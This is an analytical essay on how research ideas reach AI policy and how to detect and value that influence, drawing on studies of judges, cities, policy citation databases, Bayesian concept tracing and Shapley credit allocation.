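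### Cities that had tested the measures themselves

Officials can have good evidence and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that applies behavioural science to government. The trials tested small changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities had helped to design the trials and knew the results, but they adopted the tested version in only 27 percent of cases.

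Stronger evidence did not make adoption much more likely. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. When it had, cities kept the new version in 67 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent when the trial had introduced a new message. The researchers think the main reason is organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every year, someone only has to leave the new wording in place, whereas a new letter needs a budget and a person to send it.

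The cities were not randomly assigned to old or new messages, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. The gap is large, however, and these measures already had the cities' attention. This suggests that an AI governance idea will move more easily from the agenda into practice if an office already does something similar. A ministry that already collects reports from developers can add a question about training compute much more easily than it can set up a new inspectorate.

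### Two weeks of economics for judges

The study most relevant to the slow spread of ideas is *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024). It examined the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week course that ran from 1976 to 1998. Its founder, Henry Manne, belonged to the law-and-economics movement, which argued that judges should consider the costs, benefits and incentives that legal rules create. Business-friendly foundations and corporations provided much of the money. The organisers paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and the judges heard lectures from economists as different as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

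The study relies on when each judge attended the course. No one assigned judges to it at random. A simple comparison of judges who attended with those who never did would be misleading, because the two groups already differed before the course and were changing at different rates. From 1977 to the late 1980s, the course usually had more applicants than places, and the organisers admitted judges in the order they applied. Those who applied too late had to wait for a later session.

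Suppose two judges on the same court want to attend in 1979. One gets a place, and the other has to wait until 1981. In 1980 the court gives both of them cases at random from the same pool, but only the first has taken the course. If her opinions have moved further towards economics since 1978 than his have, the course is the most likely reason. The researchers made this comparison for all the attenders at once with an equation that amounts to:

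outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × (1 after attending, 0 before) + other factors

Adjusting for the judge's usual level removes lasting differences between judges, such as party, and adjusting for the court's level removes anything that affected all its judges that year, including the mix of cases. γ is the estimated effect of the course after both adjustments.

The method fails if judges tended to sign up just as their views were changing for some other reason, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule this out. The president's party did not predict the year a judge went, which is reassuring, but older judges went earlier.

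### What the judges did differently

To measure language, the researchers started from a list of terms that included "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Few opinions contain these exact words, so the researchers used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. This let them score how close an entire opinion was to the vocabulary of economics, even if it contained none of the listed terms.

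After the course, judges on the circuit courts, which hear appeals, scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average opinion to about the 62nd percentile. Among judges who attended before 1987, when the ideas were newer, the increase was about half a standard deviation. Their opinions did not become more like law journals in general, and they used no more statistical language than before. The judges seem to have picked up the concepts of economics but not its quantitative methods, which is close to what Weiss meant by conceptual use.

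After attending, the judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, whose regulations the movement had criticised. This result is less certain than the one on language, because in the main analysis the judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. That earlier shift disappears under some, but not all, reasonable changes to the analysis.

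In the district courts, where trials take place, judges who had attended the course became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes. For drug crimes it was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Friedman and other instructors favoured legalising drugs, which may explain the difference. The course spent little time on criminal law, so judges may have applied a general idea about deterrence to sentencing. But the statistical checks on sentencing could not rule out an earlier trend either.

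The researchers estimate that the course might account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting by circuit judges from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They multiply their lowest estimate of the course's effect on economic cases, 5 percentage points, by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. This is a rough guess, because the 5-point estimate is statistically imprecise and comes from a sample of about 5 percent of cases.

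The lectures may not explain the whole effect. The organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to later events, and some judges took advanced courses. Attendees appointed by Republican presidents became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The study measures the combined effect of the lectures and these later contacts, much as Dafoe's field-building model would count contacts and training along with written arguments. It does not show that the judges' decisions improved, and later judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often after the course.

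### Did other judges change too?

If ideas spread from person to person, judges who worked with attenders should have changed too. Circuit judges had plenty of opportunity to influence each other, since they sit in panels of three and discuss cases at length. An early version of the study (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2017) reported that judges exposed to trained colleagues used more economic language in later opinions, but the 2024 version reports "little evidence of spillovers". *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in February 2026. Anyone who cites it as proof that ideas spread among judges is probably relying on the old draft.

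The antitrust results also weakened. In a 2022 version of their paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu listed more lenient antitrust decisions among their main findings. By 2024 they described these estimates as mostly noisy, with only about 100 cases in the central analysis.

Two other results are consistent with the ideas having spread, though neither proves it. The effect on language was much larger in courts and years with relatively few trained judges. It was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included judges who never took the course in the comparison. The researchers suggest that these judges were learning about law and economics elsewhere, perhaps at law school or from the growing number of articles on it. These judges could also have learned from the rulings of those who took the course. Judges who had taken the course wrote 28,720 lead opinions in the circuit courts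 by 2005, and later circuit court opinions cited these more than 300,000 times.

The more widely an idea spreads, the less the people who learned it first differ from everyone else, which makes the effect of teaching it harder to measure. The course's effect on language was statistically clear for three years but disappears in the long-run estimates. The judges who attended may have gone back to their old habits, or their colleagues may have caught up. The design can't distinguish these explanations, because the judges who waited for a place eventually took the course too. The researchers say they can estimate only short-run effects.

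### Attention, adoption and thinking

| Study | Who | What the researchers measured | Main result | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | State legislative offices | Clicks and webinar attendance | 28 to 34 percent more engagement than with control emails | Until the webinar |
| King, Schneer and White | Twitter users | Posts on a policy area | Extra posts equal to 62.7 percent of a day's discussion | One week |
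| Hjort and colleagues | Brazilian mayors | Use of tax reminders | 10 points higher after attending | 15 to 24 months |
| DellaVigna, Kim and Linos | American cities | Adoption of measures they had tested | 27 percent adopted | After each trial |
| Ash and colleagues | Federal judges | Language, votes and sentences | Language up 0.3 standard deviations; votes against agencies up 16 to 17 points | Up to six years |

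The emails and the news stories affected attention, but only the emails went to policymakers. The studies of mayors and cities measured adoption, which comes after agenda-setting. The mayors also changed their beliefs for more than a year, but only about the usefulness of one kind of letter. Of the officials in these studies, only the judges began to reason differently across many decisions. They did not set an agenda in the usual sense, because judges have to decide the cases people bring them.

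The treatments also varied widely in strength. The judges had two weeks of teaching from famous economists, and the mayors had 45 minutes. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer with 20 or 30 minutes a year for each AI proposal. The size of the effect on judges is therefore a poor guide to what a policy paper can do.

None of these designs could measure the influence of a concept like the compute threshold, which spread for years through papers, conferences, job moves and the press, because an experiment needs a comparison group that the idea has not reached. Suppose researchers brief half the officials in a ministry on compute thresholds. After a year, 20 percent of those briefed use the concept, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Five years later, after many meetings and newspaper articles, 60 percent of both groups use it. A researcher who compared the groups only then would find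 no effect, even if the briefing had started the concept's spread.

There are also too few governments for a similar experiment on AI policy. Hjort and his co-authors could compare 1,818 mayors, but only one European Union was negotiating an AI Act, so there was no control group. If Kingdon is right that proposals wait for a policy window, an experiment that ends before the window opens will find that officials did nothing, whatever they had learned. And if dozens of papers and conversations each make an official slightly more likely to take an idea seriously, their combined effect could be large even though an experiment the size of Hjort's would not detect any one of them.

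The method used for the judges would still be useful for AI. An organisation with more applicants than places on a course for officials could draw lots for the early places, then record each year which problems all the applicants raise at work. This would show whether the course changed the officials' priorities, at least until those who had to wait took it too, but not whether it changed the law the government wrote.

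## How can slow influence be detected?

Without an experiment, anyone who wants to know whether research influenced an AI policy has to work from documents, dates and people's memories. Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, because software can count how often policy documents cite research.

### What citation counts contain

Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, matched 18,343,140 academic publications from 2010 to 2019 with the references in Overton, a large database of policy documents. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 3.9 percent of the publications at least once.

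Policy documents had cited 6.47 percent of publications from 2010, but only 0.78 percent of those from 2019. An evaluator who checks a year after a paper comes out will therefore usually find nothing, even if officials later use the paper. The figures don't show how long citation typically takes, because they compare different papers instead of following the same ones over time.

Counts of citations in policy documents put AI research at a particular disadvantage. Policy documents cited 12.34 percent of publications in the social sciences and humanities, but 0.93 percent in mathematics and computer science. They cited 4.4 percent of journal articles but only about 0.4 percent of conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. Fang and his co-authors also counted only publications that had a DOI, a permanent identifier for documents, and appeared in Web of Science,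 an academic index. Such a count would miss the many reports that AI governance researchers publish on their own organisations' websites.

Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, started from the policy documents instead, and found that 7.7 percent of the 17.5 million in Overton in June 2025 cited any scholarly work. Among think tank documents, 31.0 percent did, compared with 4.7 percent of government documents. Documents on legal topics were the least likely to cite research. Overton counts a think tank's report as a policy document, so a policy citation may only mean that one research organisation has read another's work.

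The researchers suggest that government officials may make little use of research, or may consult it without citing it. Overton also misses some genuine references, because its software is designed to avoid recording false ones and works less well on documents in languages such as Chinese and Japanese.

Research often reaches government second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited policy documents that drew on science, those documents came most often from think tanks, while the cited documents that drew on no science usually came from other government bodies. An investigator who searches government documents only for the original paper will miss its influence through a think tank's report, so she also needs to check what the cited reports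 cite.

These channels are also partisan. US House committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did. Left- and right-leaning think tanks cited their own side about five times as often as the other. A concept could therefore be common in one party's sources and almost unknown in the other's, and it could seem to disappear when the majority changes. Kim and colleagues point out that citations leave out staff moves, lobbying, media coverage and private briefings. Their data show who cites whom, but not whether the citing document represents the research correctly.

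### Why conceptual use rarely leaves a citation

Conceptual use often affects which questions officials ask, and there may then be no statement for a footnote to support. If an official adds a line to a form asking developers how much training compute they used, she has nowhere to cite the paper that gave her the idea. She may also have forgotten the paper, as many of the officials Weiss interviewed had forgotten their sources.

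Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018), in *Does citation matter?*, tested citation as a measure of influence by reading policy documents instead of relying on software. They collected 86 documents on childhood obesity that the government of New South Wales, Australia, produced between 2000 and 2015. They had to request 28 percent of them from the health ministry because they were not public. Twenty-seven of the 86 cited peer-reviewed research on obesity, but only 21 of those 27 were public, so an automated search of public websites would have missed at least six.

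Some documents quoted findings without giving a source. Others described workshops or consultations with researchers but did not cite the research discussed. The study also left out ministers' briefing notes and the minutes of internal meetings, which were likely to be confidential. Officials would be most likely to explain in those records why they had begun to see a problem differently.

The citations that did exist were hard to interpret. Two papers, from 1999 and 2002, each appeared in eight documents, and the researchers suspected that officials had copied some references from earlier documents. They often could not tell whether a study had informed a decision or just supported one already made. They found that this method could not establish whether research had changed officials' understanding, and they suggested asking the policymakers. The study covers one subject in one Australian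 state. But that government was paying for obesity research and commissioning reviews of it, so citations in AI policy documents are unlikely to be much easier to interpret.

A low citation count is therefore weak evidence that a paper had no influence. A high count shows that people who write policy documents know the paper, but not how it affected their thinking.

### What research organisations report

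Research organisations could fill part of this gap, since they know whom they have advised and where their former fellows work. GovAI's annual report for 2025 lists 28 publications and eight other pieces, and describes its events, training programmes, and advice to companies and governments. GovAI spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice its 2024 spending.

The most informative figure about results is that about 60 percent of GovAI's former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. It is useful because staff moves are one of the channels of influence that citation data miss. But GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows (the director's introduction to the same report gives 74). People selected this competitively might well have found jobs in the field anyway. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, and it could learn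 more by collecting the same information on applicants it nearly accepted.

GovAI does not measure the spread of any idea. It mentions a growing number of requests for its expertise but does not give the number. It also claims that its researchers "helped develop the concept of agent infrastructure", but does not claim that any government or company has since used it.

The lack of a measure is not evidence that GovAI's ideas failed to spread. Organisations write annual reports partly for donors, and advice to officials is often private. Two of the four events GovAI describes in detail took place under the Chatham House Rule, so an official who picked up an idea there could use it but not reveal who said it.

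### Tracing one concept

Agent infrastructure is a convenient concept to trace because its definition is recent and fairly precise. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods online. In January 2025, Alan Chan and seven co-authors proposed agent infrastructure, meaning shared technical systems outside the agents that manage how they deal with people, institutions and each other. These systems would link an agent's actions to someone responsible, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. One example is a login system that ties an agent to its user.

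An investigator should begin by dating the first use of the phrase, searching academic databases, news archives and company websites for it and, separately, for the same idea in other words. This can establish only the earliest known use, but it guards against crediting a paper that repeated somebody else's term. Nerlich's search for "frontier AI" corrected an error of this kind. The investigator should also save the earliest version of each document, because researchers revise their papers and a later version may contain wording taken from a law. The paper would then seem to have influenced the law when the law had influenced the paper.

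She would then count the policy documents that use the term each year, as a share of all policy documents about AI. Suppose 10 documents out of 1,000 use it in one year and 40 out of 8,000 use it two years later. The number has quadrupled, but the share has fallen from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Someone who looked only at the number would mistake the growth of AI policy for the spread of the concept. She would also need to count documents by the concept's authors and their employers separately, because one productive organisation could otherwise look like a trend.

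The set of institutions has to stay the same from year to year. When Fang and colleagues used Overton in 2020, about 14.5 percent of its documents cited research. Five years later, Murat and colleagues found 7.7 percent. The database grew from 2.73 million documents to 17.5 million in that time, and Murat and colleagues report that it contains a rising proportion of government documents, which seldom cite research. The fall may therefore reflect the documents Overton added more than any change in how often officials cite research.

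Next, the investigator should compare the use of "agent infrastructure" with that of rival terms, such as "agent protocols" and "agent identity". If all of them become more common at the same rate, officials are probably just writing more about agents. If "agent infrastructure" gains while the others decline, general interest in agents can't explain the change. This comparison also reduces the risk of missing an idea that has succeeded under another name.

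A shared definition is better evidence of influence than a shared term, because a long match, like the twenty words common to the British taskforce and GovAI, is unlikely to be a coincidence. An odd detail, such as an error or an arbitrary number, makes coincidence even less likely. If a ministry listed the three functions of agent infrastructure in the same order and in nearly the same words as Chan and his co-authors, the match would be hard to explain as chance. The investigator would still have to search for the passage elsewhere, because both may have copied a third text.

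Officials can also adopt a term without its meaning. Software companies use "agent infrastructure" for the servers and tools that run agents. A ministry that promised to fund it in that sense would add to a count of the term's uses without taking up Chan's proposal. Officials can also adopt an idea under another name. They have done both with "frontier AI", if the term originally meant a general-purpose model capable enough to endanger the public.

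| | Original meaning included | Original meaning missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the models "frontier" | British taskforce's definition, September 2023 | Frontier Model Forum's definition, July 2023 |
| Uses another term | Biden's executive order, October 2023 ("dual-use foundation model") | Utah's law requiring chatbots to identify themselves |

A software search for "frontier" models would have counted the companies' definition and missed the executive order. To avoid both errors, somebody has to code the passages by reading each one and answering the same fixed questions about it. For agent infrastructure, the questions might follow Entman's four parts of a frame: whether the passage presents agents that nobody is accountable for as a problem, what cause it gives, whom it names as responsible, and whether it proposes a shared system as the remedy.

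Two people should code each passage separately, with the term, author and date blacked out so that their expectations don't affect how they read it. They also need a sample of passages about agents that never contained the term, to detect whether the idea spread without it. If the two coders often disagree, the questions are too vague and the results are unreliable.

### Asking officials without prompting them

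Documents can't show where an official came across an idea, but she may be able to tell an interviewer. However, the interviewer's questions may suggest the answer. If he asks whether GovAI's paper influenced her, she may say yes to be polite, or because she feels she ought to have read it.

Advocacy evaluators have a method that reduces this problem. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes interviews with "bellwethers", influential people whose jobs require them to follow many areas of policy. The group developed the method to evaluate a foundation's campaign for universal preschool in California. Interviewees knew only that the conversation would be about education policy for children. The interviewer first asked which three issues of any kind topped the state's policy agenda, so anyone who mentioned preschool did so unprompted.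 Later questions covered preschool specifically, including who supported and opposed it and how likely the state was to establish it within five years.

In *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, Coffman and Reed advise that at least half the interviewees have no special connection to the issue. People who work on preschool, for example, would mention it whether or not a campaign had reached them. The evaluators interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, which let them look for change over time. However, the second round added 30 local figures, so any difference between the two totals would partly reflect the change in who was interviewed.

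The preschool interviews measured whether an issue was on the agenda and how people talked about it. For a concept like agent infrastructure, the interviewer also needs to find out where officials got the idea. He could tell them that the subject was AI policy and ask what they would want in place before companies released more capable agents. If an official described something like agent infrastructure, he would ask where she first came across it. He would wait until the end to show her a list of possible sources, including one paper that did not exist. If many officials said they remembered the invented paper, he could not trust their memories of the real ones.

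Even a careful interview depends on memory, so the interviewer should start soon after the idea appears and ask again every year or two. An official who can't name a source may still have been influenced by one.

### Predictions

An investigator who decides what counts as influence after seeing the data will probably find some. Before she collects data, she should publish her search terms, her coding questions and the results she expects. She might predict that by the end of 2028 at least 10 of 50 named public bodies will describe two of the three functions of agent infrastructure, whatever terms they use. She should also predict what she would find if the research had made no difference. For example, if agents cause so much trouble that every government wants to identify them, she would expect bodies that never had contact with the authors to act as early as similar bodies that did.

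An investigator should also state in her prediction where she will look for influence. According to GovAI, Chan had started to contribute to a European code of practice on informing people when they are dealing with an AI system. Naming that code in advance would make the test much fairer than choosing it after finding a familiar phrase there. The investigator should trace several concepts from the same year, including obscure ones, to avoid counting only successes.

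### How much each clue is worth

Once the investigator has her clues, she has to decide how far each one should change her mind. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, is one way to do this:

odds after the clue = odds before × (probability of the clue if officials drew on the paper ÷ probability of the clue if they did not)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 30 percent probability that officials drew on a paper. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. She then finds the paper's term in their document, which she considers twice as likely if they drew on the paper as if they did not. The odds double to 0.86, a probability of about 46 percent. If she instead finds a near-identical definition, which she considers twenty times as likely if they drew on the paper,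 the odds rise to 8.6 and the probability to about 90 percent.

It may help to imagine 1,000 such cases. Officials drew on the paper in 300 of them and not in the other 700.

| What the document contains | Officials drew on the paper | They did not | Probability that they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's term | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| A near-identical definition | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| The term without that definition | 180 | 273 | 40% |

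Only a fifth of the officials who drew on the paper copied its definition. But a copied definition is strong evidence that an official drew on the paper, because hardly anyone who hadn't would have written the same one.

If the investigator finds both the term and the definition, the probability stays at 90 percent. Anyone who copies the definition also copies the term it defines, and all 67 documents with the definition contain the term, so finding the term in them adds nothing. Multiplying 2 by 20 would raise the probability to about 94 percent, which is too high. Multiplication is valid only for independent clues, meaning that once she knows whether officials drew on the paper, finding one clue makes the other no more or less likely.

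The order in which she finds the clues makes no difference. Among documents that use the term, the definition appears in 60 of the 240 influenced ones (25 percent) and 7 of the 280 others (2.5 percent). If she finds the term first, the definition is only ten times as likely under influence, and multiplying that by the term's factor of 2 gives the same factor of 20.

The last row of the table shows why failed searches matter. If the investigator finds the term, looks for a matching definition and finds none, she should lower her estimate from 46 percent to 40. If she reports only the matches, she will overstate the influence.

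Other clues can depend on each other in less obvious ways. The same person may account for both a staff move from a think tank to a ministry and a sentence copied from the think tank's work. An official may sincerely name a paper in an interview because a newspaper reported that it shaped the law. An unprompted account from an official who has seen neither the press coverage nor the matching text would be closer to independent evidence.

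The result also depends on how likely the match would be without influence. If the researchers and the officials could both have copied an earlier report, the definition might appear in 35 of the 700 uninfluenced cases instead of 7, and the probability of influence would fall from 90 percent to 63. The starting estimate matters too. An investigator who began at 10 percent would reach only 69 percent after finding the definition. If she chose the paper because she had noticed the shared term, her starting estimate may already include that clue, in which case updating on it again would count it twice.

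A 90 percent probability that officials drew on the paper, even if well founded, would not mean that the paper led them to adopt the policy. They might have already chosen the policy and needed a definition for it, as the British government probably did when it renamed its taskforce.

Evaluators have used this kind of reasoning on real campaigns. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes contribution tracing, using a campaign for universal health care in Ghana as its example. Evaluators using this method set explicit criteria for collecting evidence, partly to reduce the tendency to notice only what supports their own theory. BetterEvaluation also describes a similar analysis of research in Uganda by IIED, an environment and development institute.

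The precision of the numbers can mislead people. Fairfield and Charman (2017) warn in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* that nobody can specify probabilities unambiguously in this kind of research. They still recommend writing the numbers down, because it shows exactly where scholars disagree. Two investigators may accept the same documents and dates, but one may give the matching definition a factor of 20 and the other a factor of 4. If they differ because one suspects an earlier common source, they can look for it.

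## How much should slow influence count?

People can agree that officials drew on a paper and still disagree about how much its influence was worth. The officials might have adopted the same policy a month later without the paper, or the policy might have done harm. A funder deciding whether to pay for more such papers has to estimate how likely each possibility is.

### A formula for the value of an idea

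Research deserves credit only for the difference it made. For each year, that difference is how much more likely an idea was to be in force because of the research. The value of the research is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the good or harm the idea did that year:

V = Σ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] × b(t)

- **V** is the value of the research.
- **t** is the year, counted from when the research came out. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every year from 1 to T, the last year that matters.
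- **p₁(t)** is the probability that the idea is in force in year t, given the research.
- **p₀(t)** is the probability that it would have been in force in year t without the research, which is the counterfactual.
- **b(t)** is the good the idea does in year t if it is in force. It is negative if the idea does harm.

A law is "in force" in the usual sense, but an idea that only affects the agenda can count as in force when officials take it seriously. b(t) is then harder to estimate, because the idea does good only through the decisions that follow.

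In this example with invented numbers, research moves the adoption of an idea from year 5 to year 3, and adoption is certain either way. The difference between p₁ and p₀ is then 1 in years 3 and 4, and 0 in every other year. The idea does 1 unit of good in an ordinary year, but 100 units in the one year when the government has to decide whether to let a company release a dangerous model. If that decision falls in year 4, the research is worth 1 + 100 = 101. If it falls in year 8, the research is worth only 1 + 1 = 2, because officials would have had the idea by then anyway.

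Governments can also reverse a policy. The second row of the table adds a 10 percent chance each year that the government permanently repeals the policy and counts the value up to year 8.

| | Crucial decision in year 4 | Crucial decision in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No repeal | 101 | 2 |
| 10 percent chance of repeal each year | about 90 | about −12 |

The number is negative because early adoption makes the policy less likely to be in force in year 8, when the government needs it. A policy adopted in year 3 has to survive five years, and its chance of doing so is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. A policy adopted in year 5 has to survive only three years, and its chance is 73 percent.

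This result depends on the repeal being permanent. The loss disappears if the pressures that would have produced the policy in year 5 bring it back after an early repeal. It also disappears if a new president would revoke the policy whether his predecessor adopted it early or late.

### How long does a policy change last?

People who evaluate campaigns usually make an assumption about how much sooner research or advocacy brought about a change that would have come anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff reports in *How long do policy changes matter?* that evaluators in the effective altruism movement typically assume about five years. As one example, he cites an estimate by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, that a climate group brought forward American regulation of coal plants by 18 months. Founders Pledge called the figure "highly uncertain".

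Freitas-Groff compared this assumption with the history of more than 800 state policies that American voters passed or rejected in referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Votes that close could easily have gone the other way, so the rejected proposals show roughly what would have happened to the successful ones if they had failed. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed, so p₁ − p₀ was still about 0.4.

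A gap of about 40 percentage points over a hundred years adds up to roughly 40 extra years in force. Freitas-Groff estimates the average at 100 years or more, but that figure depends on the gap continuing to shrink slowly long after his data end. In reply to a reader, he said he could see using 50 to 100 years. Five years looks far too low for policies of this kind by any of these figures.

The referendums measure what happens after a proposal reaches the ballot, whereas the aim of agenda-setting research is to get it there. Freitas-Groff thinks this earlier step matters more when nobody else is pursuing the proposal. Supporters often try again after a narrow defeat, but a proposal can't pass if nobody makes it. He estimates an effect of around 60 percentage points for a successful campaign, though he calls the assumption behind that figure fairly strong.

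AI rules will probably last less well. Freitas-Groff argues that policies persist because people stop paying attention to them after the vote. He found that policies put to referendum persisted less when the vote had received more news coverage, and he saw signs that taxes and other negotiable policies often come back in a weaker form after they fail. AI gets a great deal of attention, and legislators can easily haggle over a number such as a compute threshold. Biden's executive order on AI, for example, lasted less than fifteen months.

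A reader of his post also pointed out that evaluators may deliberately choose a short period to offset a generous estimate of the yearly benefit. In that case, changing five years to a hundred without lowering the yearly estimate would overstate the value.

### Would someone else have had the idea?

p₀ is the hardest number to estimate, but the history of science provides some evidence. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that scientists had independently made similar discoveries in thousands of cases. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those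 that only one person is known to have made.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this claim on citation data. They searched more than 40 million journal articles and identified 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, meaning later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the papers it built on. They then looked for papers that had displaced the same predecessor. In 1953, for example, Watson and Crick's double helix replaced a mistaken model of DNA by Pauling and Corey, and Franklin and Gosling rejected that model the same year. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, while funding and collaboration affect how and when they happen.

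The method finds papers that replaced the same earlier paper, but it can't establish that each team would have succeeded without the other. DNA is a poor example of independent discovery, since Watson and Crick relied on Franklin's X-ray data.

Merton also noted that historians know which scientists made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same question and failed. So nobody knows how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely by a given date. He warned that if funders support only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. An idea's p₀ can therefore be close to 0 for next year but close to 1 for twenty years from now.

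Early research on compute looks like a multiple discovery. Hwang's paper and OpenAI's measurement of training runs appeared two months apart in 2018, and both relied on facts that anyone could have looked up. If neither had appeared, somebody else would probably have drawn attention to compute within a few years. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because officials could have chosen many other numbers, and someone else would not necessarily have arrived at the same one later.

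Merton also denied that duplicate discoveries are a waste. Scientists often overlook a published finding until somebody makes it again, so several announcements are more likely to be noticed than one. The same may be true of policy ideas. Suppose five research groups promote the same idea, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of getting officials to notice it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent, compared with 76 percent for four groups. Each group adds only about 7 percentage points to what the other four achieve, so a funder who judged them one at a time might drop all five and lose the entire 83 percent chance.

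### Dividing the credit

The separate contributions of those five groups add up to 36 points, although together they achieve 83. When several contributors are each necessary, their separate contributions instead add up to more than they achieve together.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) defines an agent's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with that agent minus the value of the world without it. Suppose a paper, a crisis that made it relevant, and an official who promoted it were each necessary for a government to adopt a rule on AI. By this definition, each is responsible for 100 percent of the rule. Each claim is true on its own, but adding them gives 300 percent because it counts the same rule three times.

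The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides credit into shares that always add up to 100 percent. Each contributor's share is what its arrival adds, averaged over every order in which the contributors could arrive one at a time. If an outcome requires a paper, a crisis and an official, there are six possible orders, and whichever arrives last gets all the credit in that order because nothing happens until then. Each is last in two of the six, so each gets a third.

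The two methods also differ when one contributor could have replaced another. Sempere's example is the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz.

| Case | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A paper, a crisis and an official, all necessary | 100% each | One third each |
| Newton and Leibniz, either of whom would have been enough | 0% each | One half each |
| Two papers, either of which would have been enough, and a necessary official | 0% for each paper, 100% for the official | One sixth for each paper, two thirds for the official |

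Shapley shares depend on how an evaluator groups the contributors. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state runs a vaccination programme and a charity sends reminders, which lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, though the same people were vaccinated. In the AI case, a paper with nineteen necessary authors could count as nineteen contributors, which would cut the official's share from a third to one twenty-first. An evaluator could also treat the crisis as background, since it is not a person or organisation that needs credit, and give the paper and the official half each.

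Shapley shares are a good way to assign praise. If research organisations used them in their annual reports and agreed on how to group the contributors, their claims could not add up to more than the total influence. A funder deciding what to support needs the counterfactual figure, because it tells her what her money would change. Suppose she can help pay for a project worth 3 units that another donor will almost certainly fund anyway, or pay for one worth 1 unit that has no other donor. Splitting the credit equally with the other donor would give her 1.5 units for the first project and make it look better, even though her money would change almost nothing there.

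Sempere disagrees and thinks donors should maximise their Shapley value. In one of his cases, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units that needs all their money, or fund separate projects worth 10 units each. If both want the largest counterfactual impact, both choose the joint project, because each can then claim all 15 units. The world gets 15 units instead of 20. This can happen when donors decide separately, but Alice and Bob could also avoid it by talking and comparing the totals.

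*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* called the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation. A reader objected that to choose well, donors have to predict how others will react anyway, and that the Shapley value adds nothing once they have done so. The author agreed that the Shapley value was the wrong tool.

In practice, people often just pick a number. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog. In a discussion on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a commenter gave Open Philanthropy around 50 percent of the credit for a pooled fund and said he chose that figure mostly because it was an obvious one to settle on.

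### When influence does harm

If an idea is harmful, b(t) is negative, and the sooner or more widely research spreads the idea, the more damage the research does. Some people in the AI safety movement believe that research has already spread harmful ideas in this way.

Muehlhauser wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included the network of AI safety institutes, the EU's Code of Practice (then still a draft), companies' responsible scaling policies, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that his best guess was that these efforts had done more harm than good, though he called it "very much not a confident guess".

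Habryka thought the export controls had become a cause of an arms race between the United States and China. He considered the scaling policies largely ineffectual and believed they had delayed regulation that doesn't rely on companies to supervise themselves. The EU's AI Act seemed very bad to him, although he found it much harder to judge the effect of the people who had helped draft it. He also thought Biden's executive order had mixed up near-term harms with the risk of extinction, and so made concern about extinction a partisan matter. He was least sure about the order, which he thought had also done a lot of good.

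He blamed many of these problems on secrecy. People who worked privately with officials often could not say what really worried them, so they attached their proposals to more fashionable issues and lost support when the political mood changed.

Muehlhauser's post does not fully answer this. He argued that public argument has limited effect while the evidence about AI risk is unclear and AI failures have caused few deaths. That is a good reason to do quiet work as well, but only if the quiet work had good results, which Habryka doubts. They agree more than their exchange suggests, since both consider a lack of political will the main obstacle.

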